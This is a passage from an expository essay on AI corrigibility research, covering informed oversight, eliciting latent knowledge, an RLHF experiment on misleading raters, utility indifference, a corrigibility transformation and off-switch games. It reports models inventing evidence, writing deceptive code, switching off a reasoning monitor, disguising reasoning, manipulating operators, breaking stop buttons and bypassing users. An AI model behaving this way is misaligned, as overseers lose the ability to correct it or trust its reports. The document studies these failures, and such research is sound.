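Dai then suggested that the overseer could rely on past results, approving actions of a type that has turned out well even if she doesn't know why. Christiano answered that an action could look successful without being so, and that the agent could know why when she did not. Dai also asked about explanations, which Christiano said fall short for two reasons. First, she sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and the agent proposing it has little reason to tell her. A second AI could argue against the action, but whether such debates work is an open question. Second, the agent may know things through complicated regularities in its training data that no explanation brings out. She could study the same data, but she might not learn as much from it.

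Dai asked whether the overseer could imagine having thought of the action herself, and rate it on that basis. She would sometimes approve an action with bad effects she hadn't foreseen, but so do people who make their own decisions. Christiano thought the cases differed, because someone who works out a sophisticated plan normally understands why it works, unless she was lucky or found it by a very powerful search. Dai pointed out that people also rely on what has worked before. The owner of a network, for example, might try several defences and keep one that merely stops her alarm from going off. I think Dai is right that the difference is one of degree, but it matters because the owner tries only a few defences, while training can push an agent through an enormous number.

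Christiano acknowledged that part of the disagreement came from mixing up two proposals. In the first, the agent earns approval only for benefits the overseer can foresee, so it is fairly safe but falls behind its rivals. In the second, the agent earns reward for results the overseer sees afterwards, so it can keep up but has a reason to fake the results. He added that the first kind of agent also becomes risky once the overseer approves of an action because similar ones went well.

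A guest on AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, still defended the cautious option, describing a training method that rates one step at a time, as in the reply Rice summarised. Later rewards do not reinforce the current step, and if the human doesn't see how that step leads to a reward hack (a way of scoring well without doing the task), by default she doesn't reward it. This does little for the broken backup, where the assistant gains immediately by saying nothing and there is no odd step for the user to mark down.

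### Getting a model to report what it knows

Christiano planned to make the overseer stronger until she knew everything the agent knew. In December 2021 he and two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, described the remaining difficulty as a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. The task is to train a model to answer questions truthfully about facts it has learned that don't show up in its ordinary output.

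In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the owner watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI predicts events well enough that its internal state represents the theft, but the owner still sees a diamond on her screen. She therefore trains a reporter, an extra component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" She trains it on cases where she is confident of the answer.

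Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator translates what the AI knows into an answer. The human simulator works out what the owner would believe from the camera footage and tells her that. The two agree wherever her beliefs are correct, but give different answers when the thief has used the picture, which is when she most needs the truth. In the folder example, the direct translator would tell the user that the backup had failed, while the human simulator would tell her that all was well because her screen showed a green icon.

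Errors in the training answers make the problem worse. If the owner labels 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong, the direct translator matches her labels 980 times and the human simulator can match all 1,000, so training that rewards agreement with her will select the simulator. Designers could favour simpler reporters, hoping that the honest one is simple. But the AI may represent the world so differently from her that translation is complicated, and a model of what she would believe may then be simpler. Christiano and his colleagues tried a series of such strategies and found a possible counterexample to each.

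As of 2026 there is no generally accepted solution to this worst case. The owner only needs to learn the facts the AI has that bear on her question, not understand everything it does. A reliable direct translator would let the overseer get two of the three behaviours, informing and transparency, by asking, even from an agent that would not volunteer anything, though she would still have to think of the question.

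### An experiment with hurried raters

If Christiano is right, training on the ratings of poorly informed people will make a model better at looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a common way to train chatbots, developers collect human ratings, train a reward model to imitate them, and train the chatbot to get high scores from that model.

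Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained it separately with each of two reward models, one built from judgements on this kind of task and the other from general chatbot preferences. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. They had too few human ratings to build a reward model for this task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because they had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

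They then sampled 250 questions for each task and had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The 35 raters for the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that the raters accepted as correct.

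| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. The raters did not put in less effort, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The model trained for the programming task wrote tangled code that was hard to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the raters devised. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

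They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes are one practical approach to eliciting latent knowledge. A similar probe had scored 99.3 per cent, where chance is 50, at detecting a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code. On the new model it did little better than chance. A probe can find only what a model represents, so perhaps this model did not represent its programs as wrong.

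Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the code and found serious faults in the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. The model in training saw only the start of the passage, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases was too little to determine the answer. In their re-run of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

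Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full passage for both sides and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original training it had stayed near 50, which is chance. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the change of model or the added reasoning may explain why the misleading trend disappeared. They re-ran only one setting and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, but dispute how far the experiment shows models doing so in standard training.

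Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a December 2025 version of the critique. They said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to represent people with no time to check a long article. This setup is a reasonable stand-in for an uninformed overseer. But the informed oversight problem also requires an agent that knows more than the overseer. In most of the reading questions, the model could not have known the answer, so it was bluffing rather than withholding knowledge.

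The programming result is stronger. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The result is still reasonable evidence that rewarding programs for passing easy checks produces incorrect programs that get past human checkers. Because the probe failed, it remains unclear whether the model knew those programs were wrong.

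## Utility indifference

With utility indifference, the agent keeps its existing goal, and its designers add a term to its utility function that makes being switched off worth exactly as much to it as continuing to run. Unlike an approval-directed agent, it doesn't need to predict that its overseer wants it to stop in order to stop when she presses the off switch.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the detonation. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the task as joining two utility functions with a switch. The AI should want to preserve the switch, even if it can modify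 itself, but should not want to prevent or cause the switch being pressed.

### How the payment works

The agent has a normal utility N, which covers its task, and a shutdown utility S, which rewards it for shutting down. It takes a first action a, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. If no one presses, it receives N. If someone does, it receives S plus a compensating term f(a), which Soares and colleagues set as follows:

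f(a) = E[N | a, no press] − E[S | a, press]

E[N | a, no press] is the normal utility the agent expects after action a, given that no one presses the button. If the probability of a press after a is q, the expected utility of a is

EU(a) = (1 − q) × E[N | a, no press] + q × (E[S | a, press] + f(a))

Substituting f(a) cancels the shutdown utility, so the last bracket also becomes E[N | a, no press], and the whole expression reduces to

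EU(a) = E[N | a, no press]

The probability q no longer appears, so until someone presses the button, the agent chooses as if it were certain that no one would. After a press, the agent can no longer change f(a), so it does best by maximising S, which means shutting down.

### The folder with a fixed goal

Suppose the goal of the assistant in the folder example is to delete the archive. Its normal utility is 10 if it deletes the archive and 0 if it doesn't, and asking a question still subtracts 1. The user can stop it only by pressing a button, and its shutdown utility is 0 if it then stops and −100 if it carries on. If it asks first, there is a 40 per cent chance that she presses the button. If it just starts deleting, there is a 5 per cent chance that she notices in time to press it.

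| | Delete at once | Ask first | Advantage of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the payment | 9.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| With the payment | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Without the payment, most of the advantage of deleting comes from keeping her away from the button. The payment removes that part, so the only remaining advantage is avoiding the penalty for the interruption. This is an improvement, because the assistant no longer has a motive to keep her uninformed. But it still doesn't ask, because her answer can't change which action best serves its goal. Asking therefore gains it nothing and lowers its utility by 1.

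It might seem that the fault lies with the goal, and that an assistant with the user's own payoffs would ask. In the original example it did, at p = 0.6. Suppose it now also has the compensating payment, and she would catch and stop four out of five deletions that she didn't want. If it asks, she tells it what she wants and has no need of the button, so asking is still worth 5. If it deletes without asking, there is a 60 per cent chance that she wanted it to, an 8 per cent chance that she didn't and fails to stop it, and a 32 per cent chance that she stops it. Given that she doesn't press the button, the expected value of deleting is

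(0.6 × 10 − 0.08 × 20) / 0.68 ≈ 6.5

The assistant therefore deletes without asking. If a stopped deletion is worth 0 to her, her expected value is 4.4 when the assistant deletes without asking and 5 when it asks. The compensation term counts each deletion she stops as if it had gone as well as the ones she lets through, most of which she wanted. This makes relying on her to catch mistakes look better to the assistant than it is for her.

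The construction does give the assistant a reason to ask one narrow question. Suppose a faulty signal leaves it unsure whether she has already pressed the button. It then weights N and S by the probability of each case. At even odds, carrying on has an expected value of −45 and stopping has a value of 0. Asking "Did you press stop?" is worth 4.5, because the assistant can finish the job if she says no. The assistant learns from her answer which of its two goals applies, but not whether either goal is the one she wants.

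### The broken button

If the assistant finds before starting that the stop button is broken, telling the user lowers its score by 0.5. The report makes a difference only if she tries to press the button, and the assistant chooses as if she won't, so reporting scores 9.5 and silence scores 10. The assistant would even break the button if that helped with the task, for example by deleting the button's script from the folder to free a little disk space.

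Soares and his co-authors themselves noted, as Carey and Everitt report, that an indifferent agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment used only for shutdown, or to make sure it receives the correct instruction. Their construction therefore doesn't even lead the agent to report a broken safety measure, which their informal definition requires.

Utility indifference also gives the assistant no reason to tell the user that the backup of her other files failed. Its goal covers only the folder, and telling her lowers its utility by 0.5. If the news might make her stop the job while she repaired the backup, an ordinary agent would have an extra reason to hide it, and the compensating term removes that reason. The assistant likewise has no reason to tell her what it plans to delete, because it loses nothing if she objects but gains nothing by inviting an objection.

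### Planning for both instructions

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, changes how the agent treats the possibility of a press. It scores a policy π, meaning a complete plan for both actions, by adding up how well the policy does in two imagined cases:

Score(π) = E[N | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)]

The word "do" means that the agent sets the instruction directly in its model of the world, regardless of what would normally have led to it. The agent has to perform well under both instructions, but it is not rewarded for making either of them more likely.

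Causal indifference repairs a serious weakness in utility indifference. Suppose the assistant could hand the deletion to a helper program that ignores the stop button but works faster, which is worth an extra 0.5. Under utility indifference, using the helper scores 10.5 and doing the work itself scores 10, because the agent disregards the case in which someone presses the button. Under causal indifference, using the helper also loses 100 in the case where the user says stop, so it scores −89.5. The causally indifferent agent therefore prepares to obey the stop button and avoids building subagents that would ignore it.

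It also has some reason to report a broken button. If the wire from the button is cut and only the user can mend it, a press leads to −100, so telling her is well worth the loss of 0.5. The agent has this reason only if the designers define the instruction as her pressing the button, because the wire then comes after the instruction. If they define it as the signal reaching the agent, the wire comes before the instruction and the agent ignores the fault, as before.

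On either definition, anything that helps the user decide whether to press the button also comes before the instruction. The agent gains nothing from her knowing about the backup or the plan, because the formula fixes what she will say. Carey and Everitt accordingly find that causal indifference does not give an agent an incentive to inform the human properly. They prove that both forms of indifference can meet their standard for human control, but only under a "bridging assumption" that an indifferent agent's behaviour leaves the human vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever what she can observe makes it the better choice. The proofs therefore assume that the human is well enough informed and don't show that the agent would keep her so.

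Taylor herself raised a different difficulty in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). Whether people press a button depends on what they want. An agent that imagines the button's position being set independently of what they want ignores most of what is likely to happen and forms strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. In one imagined case, the button stays up even though people are trying to push it down, and they may turn to bombs instead. An agent that plans for this case has reason to protect itself against the bombs. Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button sticks, but called this "brittle and unrealistic". She thought a version without causal counterfactuals would be better but was unsure whether one exists.

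### When manipulation pays for another reason

Carey and Everitt give an example in which both methods fail. An AI first decides whether to manipulate its operator and then whether to shut down. The operator is equally likely to want it to shut down or to continue. If the AI does not manipulate her, she asks for shutdown exactly when she wants it. If it does, she may not ask when she wants it.

The causally indifferent agent gets γ for manipulating her, 1 for carrying on when she lets it, and β for shutting down when she asks, where β and γ are positive constants. Its best possible score is γ + 1 + β, compared with only 1 + β for obeying her without manipulating her, so it manipulates her and then does whatever she says. The utility-indifferent agent does the same, because manipulation also gives it the highest normal reward when she doesn't ask for shutdown.

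Both agents are perfectly obedient. But when the operator wants the AI to stop and the manipulation keeps her from asking it to, her utility is −4. Her average utility over all the cases is −1/4. Carey and Everitt treat 0 as neutral, so she would have been better off if the AI had shut down at the start.

The result holds for any positive γ, however small. Indifference removes the AI's motive to manipulate the user in order to avoid shutdown, but here the AI manipulates her because its task rewards it for doing so, and the lack of a shutdown request is a side effect. The running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It might flatter people because flattery makes conversations longer, and a flattered user may also be slower to notice that she would rather stop. In the folder example, the assistant could tell the user that everything is under control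 so that she sends it fewer other requests, and she would then also stop watching what it deletes.

### Scoring actions as if the agent refused updates

A recent relative of these methods drops the payment. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a procedure for turning nearly any goal into one that accepts updates, where an update can be a change of goal or a shutdown. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any update at no cost, so that every action comes in two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. Its new reward is

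R(a) = Q(a, refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates

Q is the total future reward expected from the action under the original goal if the agent refused any update. The agent gets Q whether it refuses or accepts, plus a bonus δ if it accepts. It receives the reward as soon as it selects the action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no long-term goal to protect. The lay summary of *Corrigibility Transformation* describes this as scoring actions by how well each "would have served the original goal if updates were rejected".

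Hudson illustrates it with a gridworld, a simulated grid of tiles. The agent has to reach a target, and the direct route crosses a tile that may send a shutdown signal. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the signal. In the experiment, the target is worth 32, each step lowers that by 5 per cent, and the tile sends a signal nine times in ten. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 14, then under the original goal the direct route is worth 19.2 if the agent refuses shutdown and 1.9 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 15.6. The transformation makes the direct route worth 19.2 whether the agent accepts or refuses, then adds Hudson's δ of 8 for accepting, which brings that option to 27.2. The detour reaches at most 23.6, because it takes four extra steps to disable a signal that the agent could have refused without losing any value.

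Hudson proves that a transformed goal loses no performance as long as no one requests an update. The basic version doesn't cover subagents. An extension penalises a known set of actions that create agents unwilling to accept updates. Designers have to list those actions, whereas causal indifference discourages them without a list.

### The experiments

The first experiment had two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel for instructions. A button could disable each tile. Agents were meant to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the other. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times and tested it with both tiles active at the start.

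| Training | Accepted designated shutdown | Disabled designated channel |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| No option to refuse | 0.0% | 62.5% |

The tile sent a signal only 90 per cent of the time, so 89.1 per cent is about as high as acceptance could go. The last row shows how a plain ban on refusal can fail, since agents that could not refuse a signal mostly learned to stop it from being sent.

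In the second experiment, the agent earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered an update to a policy that avoided unripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted the update in about 95 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5 per cent for standard training. Agents with no option to refuse learned to keep away from the supervised fruit. When fruit was plentiful, a large reward for updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, but acceptance fell to 74 per cent when fruit was scarce, and these agents often passed by a ripe fruit to look for a supervised one.

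This comes close to a test of openness, because the transformed agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. It makes no effort to hide the unripe fruit it picks. But if it picks ten unripe fruits out of sight, its reward gives it no reason to mention them.

The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave them 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and instructed them to do so. Hudson also told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and that their code would not run if the monitor detected the exploit. When the models had the goal of passing the tests without getting caught, and could switch off the monitor, they switched it off in 73.4 per cent of tasks. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent. The average rate at which they tried to disguise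 their reasoning fell from 17.3 to 0.1 per cent. Nearly all of that drop came from Kimi-K2.5, whose rate fell from 46.6 to 0.2 per cent.

These figures are weaker evidence than the gridworld results. The transformed prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it, so the first drop mostly shows that they followed an instruction. The drop in disguised reasoning is more interesting, because the prompt didn't forbid disguise. But the prompt also left out the original goal's words about not getting caught, and that alone could explain much of the difference. Hudson expects training with the transformation to teach the behaviour more robustly, but has not tested this on language models.

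### Does the transformation reward asking or informing?

The new reward has no term for asking questions or reporting. The bonus δ is for accepting an update, and the agent gets it even if no update arrives, so it has no reason to give the overseer grounds for sending one. The rest of the reward comes from Q, which belongs to the original goal. The table applies all three methods to the folder example with the same figures as before. It omits δ, which adds the same amount to both options.

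| Method | Fixed goal: delete | Fixed goal: ask | User's payoffs: delete | User's payoffs: ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 10 | 9 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Causal indifference | 10 | 9 | −2 | 5 |
| Corrigibility transformation | 10 | 9 | −2 | 5 |

All three agents delete without asking if their goal is fixed as deletion. With the user's payoffs, the last two ask first, because neither treats an unpressed off switch as a sign that she is content. The payoffs and the assistant's uncertainty about what she wants lead it to ask, and an assistant with no off switch would ask for the same reason. These methods therefore don't themselves produce clarifying questions, though causal indifference and the transformation preserve them where the original goal already supports them.

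Hudson likewise leaves it to the original goal to keep a human informed enough to request shutdown when that would help. Hudson also grants that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect. Carey and Everitt's manipulated operator seems to be an example. If manipulation earns an extra γ under the original goal, it earns the same γ in Q, so the transformed agent manipulates her just as the original agent would.

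### Indifference as one part of a design

A defender of indifference can fairly say that it was only meant to remove a motive, such as the reason Armstrong's AI has to seize the detonator, and shouldn't be faulted for failing to make an AI ask or inform. Other parts of the design could do that. Carey and Everitt suggest a combination in which developers could train an agent to describe the consequences of its plans to the human, use indifference to reduce its incentive to lie about them, and use tools that inspect its internals to detect any lies that remain.

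In the folder example, indifference could lower the reward needed to get the assistant to ask. Suppose the designers reward the fixed-goal assistant for asking, whether or not the user then stops it. Without the compensating term, the assistant asks only if that reward is more than 4.1. With the term, any reward over 1 is enough. The assistant also has no incentive to word the question so that a busy user lets the deletion go ahead, because it does equally well if she presses the button. This answers part of the worry that an agent will look for loopholes in a required behaviour, though the assistant may still ask a vague question if that takes less effort.

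To make the assistant inform the user, the designers could include her gain of 4 from a repaired backup in the original goal. The assistant would then tell her about the failure under any of the three methods, for a net gain of 3.5. But the designers would have to know in advance which kinds of news she needs, and they want a corrigible agent because they may have got its goal wrong. If they leave out something that matters to her, the agent will accept any correction she sends, but it has no reason to tell her that one is needed.

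## The off-switch game

Under utility indifference, pressing the off switch gives the agent no reason to think its goal was wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the press as evidence. Its robot tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. If she switches it off, it can conclude that its planned action would have been bad for her.

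The game has one human, one robot and one proposed action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can tell her what it would like to do and wait. She then either lets it act, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

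The robot's payoff is always the same as hers.

### Why waiting is never worse

A rational human lets the robot act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore produces whichever is larger, U or 0, and its expected value is

EU(wait) = E[max(U, 0)]

Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], and switching off has a value of 0. Whatever U turns out to be, the larger of U and 0 is at least as big as either of them, so its average can't be lower than E[U] or 0. If the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. Its advantage over the better of them is the smaller of two amounts:

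Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

The first amount is the benefit the robot would give up by switching off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting.

In the folder example, suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the user wants the archive deleted. Deleting it at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.5. If the assistant waits, the user can stop a deletion she doesn't want, so waiting is worth 9.5. The difference of 1 is the expected harm she prevents. At p = 0.6, waiting is worth 6 more than the best alternative, the same as the value of information calculated earlier for a question about the archive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result as exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value.

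The argument works only if her choice depends on U. If she lets the robot act with some fixed probability q, whatever the action is worth to her, the value of waiting is q × E[U]. That is never more than the better of acting and switching itself off, so the robot has no reason to wait and would treat the off switch as something that might stop it for no good reason.

### "May I?"

A robot that waits is asking "May I?", which is about the smallest question an AI could ask, since it names one action and gets a yes or a no. This is enough for the folder, because the assistant can only delete the archive or leave it. The decorator with two whites on his sample card needs to ask more than that. Suppose the right white is worth 10, the wrong one −20 and an unpainted hall 0, and he thinks each white is equally likely to be the right one. If he can only ask "May I use this one?", she says no half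 the time and the hall stays unpainted, so his question is worth 5. If he can ask "Which one?", his question is worth 10.

The game includes a little transparency, because the robot announces its action before taking it. But the rules guarantee that the announcement is specific and that the robot does what it announced. They also guarantee that the human understands the announcement, since she already knows what the action is worth to her. The user in the earlier example, who said yes to "Shall I tidy up the archive?" without realising that she was agreeing to a deletion, would have known this in the off-switch game.

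The robot therefore never has anything to explain. It also has nothing to report, because it knows nothing about the action that the human doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that the two may have different information about the world, but in their example the robot is the one that lacks a crucial fact.

Waiting is still a behaviour derived from assumptions that the robot shares her payoffs, that it is unsure whether the action is good, that she chooses well, and that asking does not reduce the payoff. If an interruption subtracts 1, as assumed earlier, the assistant at p = 0.95 would be indifferent between asking and deleting.

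### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose now that the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whether or not she wants the archive deleted. At p = 0.95, the value of waiting is

0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45

Deleting at once is still worth 8.5, so the assistant deletes without asking. Her mistakes lower the value of waiting by 1.05. Of that, 0.95 comes from stopping deletions she wanted and only 0.1 from allowing deletions she didn't want, so the assistant bypasses her mainly because she is too cautious.

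The more confident the assistant is, the fewer mistakes she can make before it stops consulting her. The table gives the error rate above which this happens.

| Probability p that she wants it deleted | Highest error rate at which waiting is best | Choice above that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 43% | Leave |
| 0.80 | 33% | Delete |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | Delete |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | Delete |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | Delete |

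Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in their game, an assistant that is certain of what its user wants will wait for her decision only if she never errs. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

Their own model of human error is more realistic than a flat one in ten, because people in it make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human lets the robot act is

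π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, the user would stop about 12 per cent of the deletions she wanted but allow fewer than 2 per cent of those she didn't. At p = 0.95 waiting would then be worth 8.35, so the assistant would still act without her, although she almost never lets a harmful deletion through.

When the robot's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

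Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

π′ is the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow the action as it gets better for her, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her choices track her interests. The second term is the loss her corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later dropped the normal distribution and this particular model of error. It derived the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics.

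Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, so that it waits more often, makes it less useful. They find that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also warn against making the robot overconfident, because it will then be hard to correct.

### Learning to disobey

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that learns what a human wants from her orders. In each round she orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from her orders so far.

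Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she sometimes gives a poor order, a robot that acts on its estimate of her preferences can do better than one that always obeys, but only by disobeying some of the time. It obeys less as it learns her preferences, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. A less rational human eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn her preferences because her orders are weaker evidence of them.

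These results assume that the robot has the right model of what the human might care about. In simulations with ten possible actions per round, Milli and colleagues also tried robots whose models lacked some of the features that mattered to the human. These robots obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

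The folder example shows why a missing feature is so harmful. Suppose the assistant models only disk space and tidiness, and assumes that people like both. The user says "keep the archive" because an auditor may ask for it. That order can't be right under the assistant's model, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and deletes the archive.

A person in the assistant's place would ask her why she wanted to keep it. The robots in this model can't ask, so Milli and colleagues use the pattern of orders to detect the problem. Their robot obeys for the first ten rounds. For each order, it also works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence about her preferences. If it estimates her preferences as they recommend, by choosing the ones that make her orders most probable, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, its model probably lacks something,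 and it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than an ordinary learner when features were missing and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The test is a sensible safeguard, but it takes ten rounds to find a problem that one question might have revealed, and the archive may be gone by then.

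### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops the original game's assumption that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Each player makes a private observation, and then the AI acts, switches itself off or waits. If it waits, the human lets it act or stops it. The players still share one payoff, and the human is still perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal pair of policies, the one with the highest expected payoff.

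Their main example happens to be about deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code to delete some files for her. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it is. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs:

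| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose first that the assistant always waits. A user on version 1.0 doesn't know whether the code is worth +3 or −5 to her, so she expects −1 and stops it. A user on version 2.0 expects +2 and allows it. The code runs only on version 2.0, so the average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5) / 4, or 1.

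Under this arrangement, the user makes the wrong decision on both versions of the legacy code, blocking it when it is worth +3 and allowing it when it is worth −1. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth −0.5 on average, whereas running the code without asking is worth 1. With modern code, she makes the right decision on both versions, so waiting is worth 2.5 and running the code without asking is worth 0.

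The best policy is therefore to run legacy code without asking and to wait for the user's decision on modern code. This raises the average payoff from 1 to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. The assistant does better by bypassing a perfectly rational user whose payoffs it shares, which can't happen in the original game. It can happen here because the user has to decide without knowing which kind of code the assistant wants to run.

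Garber and colleagues prove that the original result still holds when the AI has no useful information that the human lacks. The AI can then always wait without loss, even if neither knows everything. If the human has no useful information that the AI lacks, the AI never needs to wait.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can wait for the human's decision less often when the human has more information or when the AI has less. In one example, an assistant has one of two kinds of code to run, and the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of the software. If she knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always waits. If she knows the full number, it waits with one kind of code and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. In another example, from the full version of the paper, an assistant fixes bugs for a user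 who may be a novice or an expert. When it can tell whether she has few, some or many bugs, it waits in the first two cases. When it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only if there are few.

A user who knows the assistant's policy can learn something from being asked. In the original file deletion example, the assistant waits only when the code is modern, so she can infer from the question that it is. The results about information also hold for a user who infers nothing from being asked, although the shared payoff can then fall when she learns more. In one such case it drops from 1/2 to 1/3, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

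### Adding messages

If private information makes the AI bypass the human, the natural remedy is to let the two talk. Garber and colleagues add one round of messages after the observations and before anyone acts. The messages affect the payoffs only through the decisions that follow.

They prove that a larger choice of messages never lowers the best payoff the two players can achieve, because the players can ignore the extra messages and do what they did before.

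In the file deletion example, two messages are enough. The assistant says whether the code is legacy or modern, and the user allows the code if it suits her version. The average payoff rises to (3 + 5) / 4, or 2, and the assistant can always wait. In general, if the AI has enough messages to pass on everything it has observed, waiting every time is optimal.

Conversely, if the user can tell the AI everything she has observed, there is an optimal policy in which the AI never waits. In the example, she could tell the assistant which version she has, and it would then decide whether to run the code, again for a payoff of 2. An assistant that asks a good question and then decides for itself therefore scores as well as one that reports what it knows and lets her decide, although someone who wants a corrigible AI would prefer the second.

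### How a few messages can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues prove that giving the AI an extra message it can send need not bring it closer to always waiting. They use a game in which the AI makes one of three observations and the human one of four. With their payoffs, two policies tie for best when the AI has two messages, and one of them always waits. Raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie and gives the result they describe. The version below makes that change and presents the observations as scripts and computers.

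The assistant has written a red, blue or grey clean-up script. Half of its scripts are grey, a quarter red and a quarter blue. The user has one of four computers, all equally likely. Only the assistant knows the script's colour, and only the user knows which computer she has.

| | Red script | Blue script | Grey script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | 20 | −40 | −2 |
| Computer 2 | −40 | 20 | −2 |
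| Computer 3 | −40 | −40 | 3 |
| Computer 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

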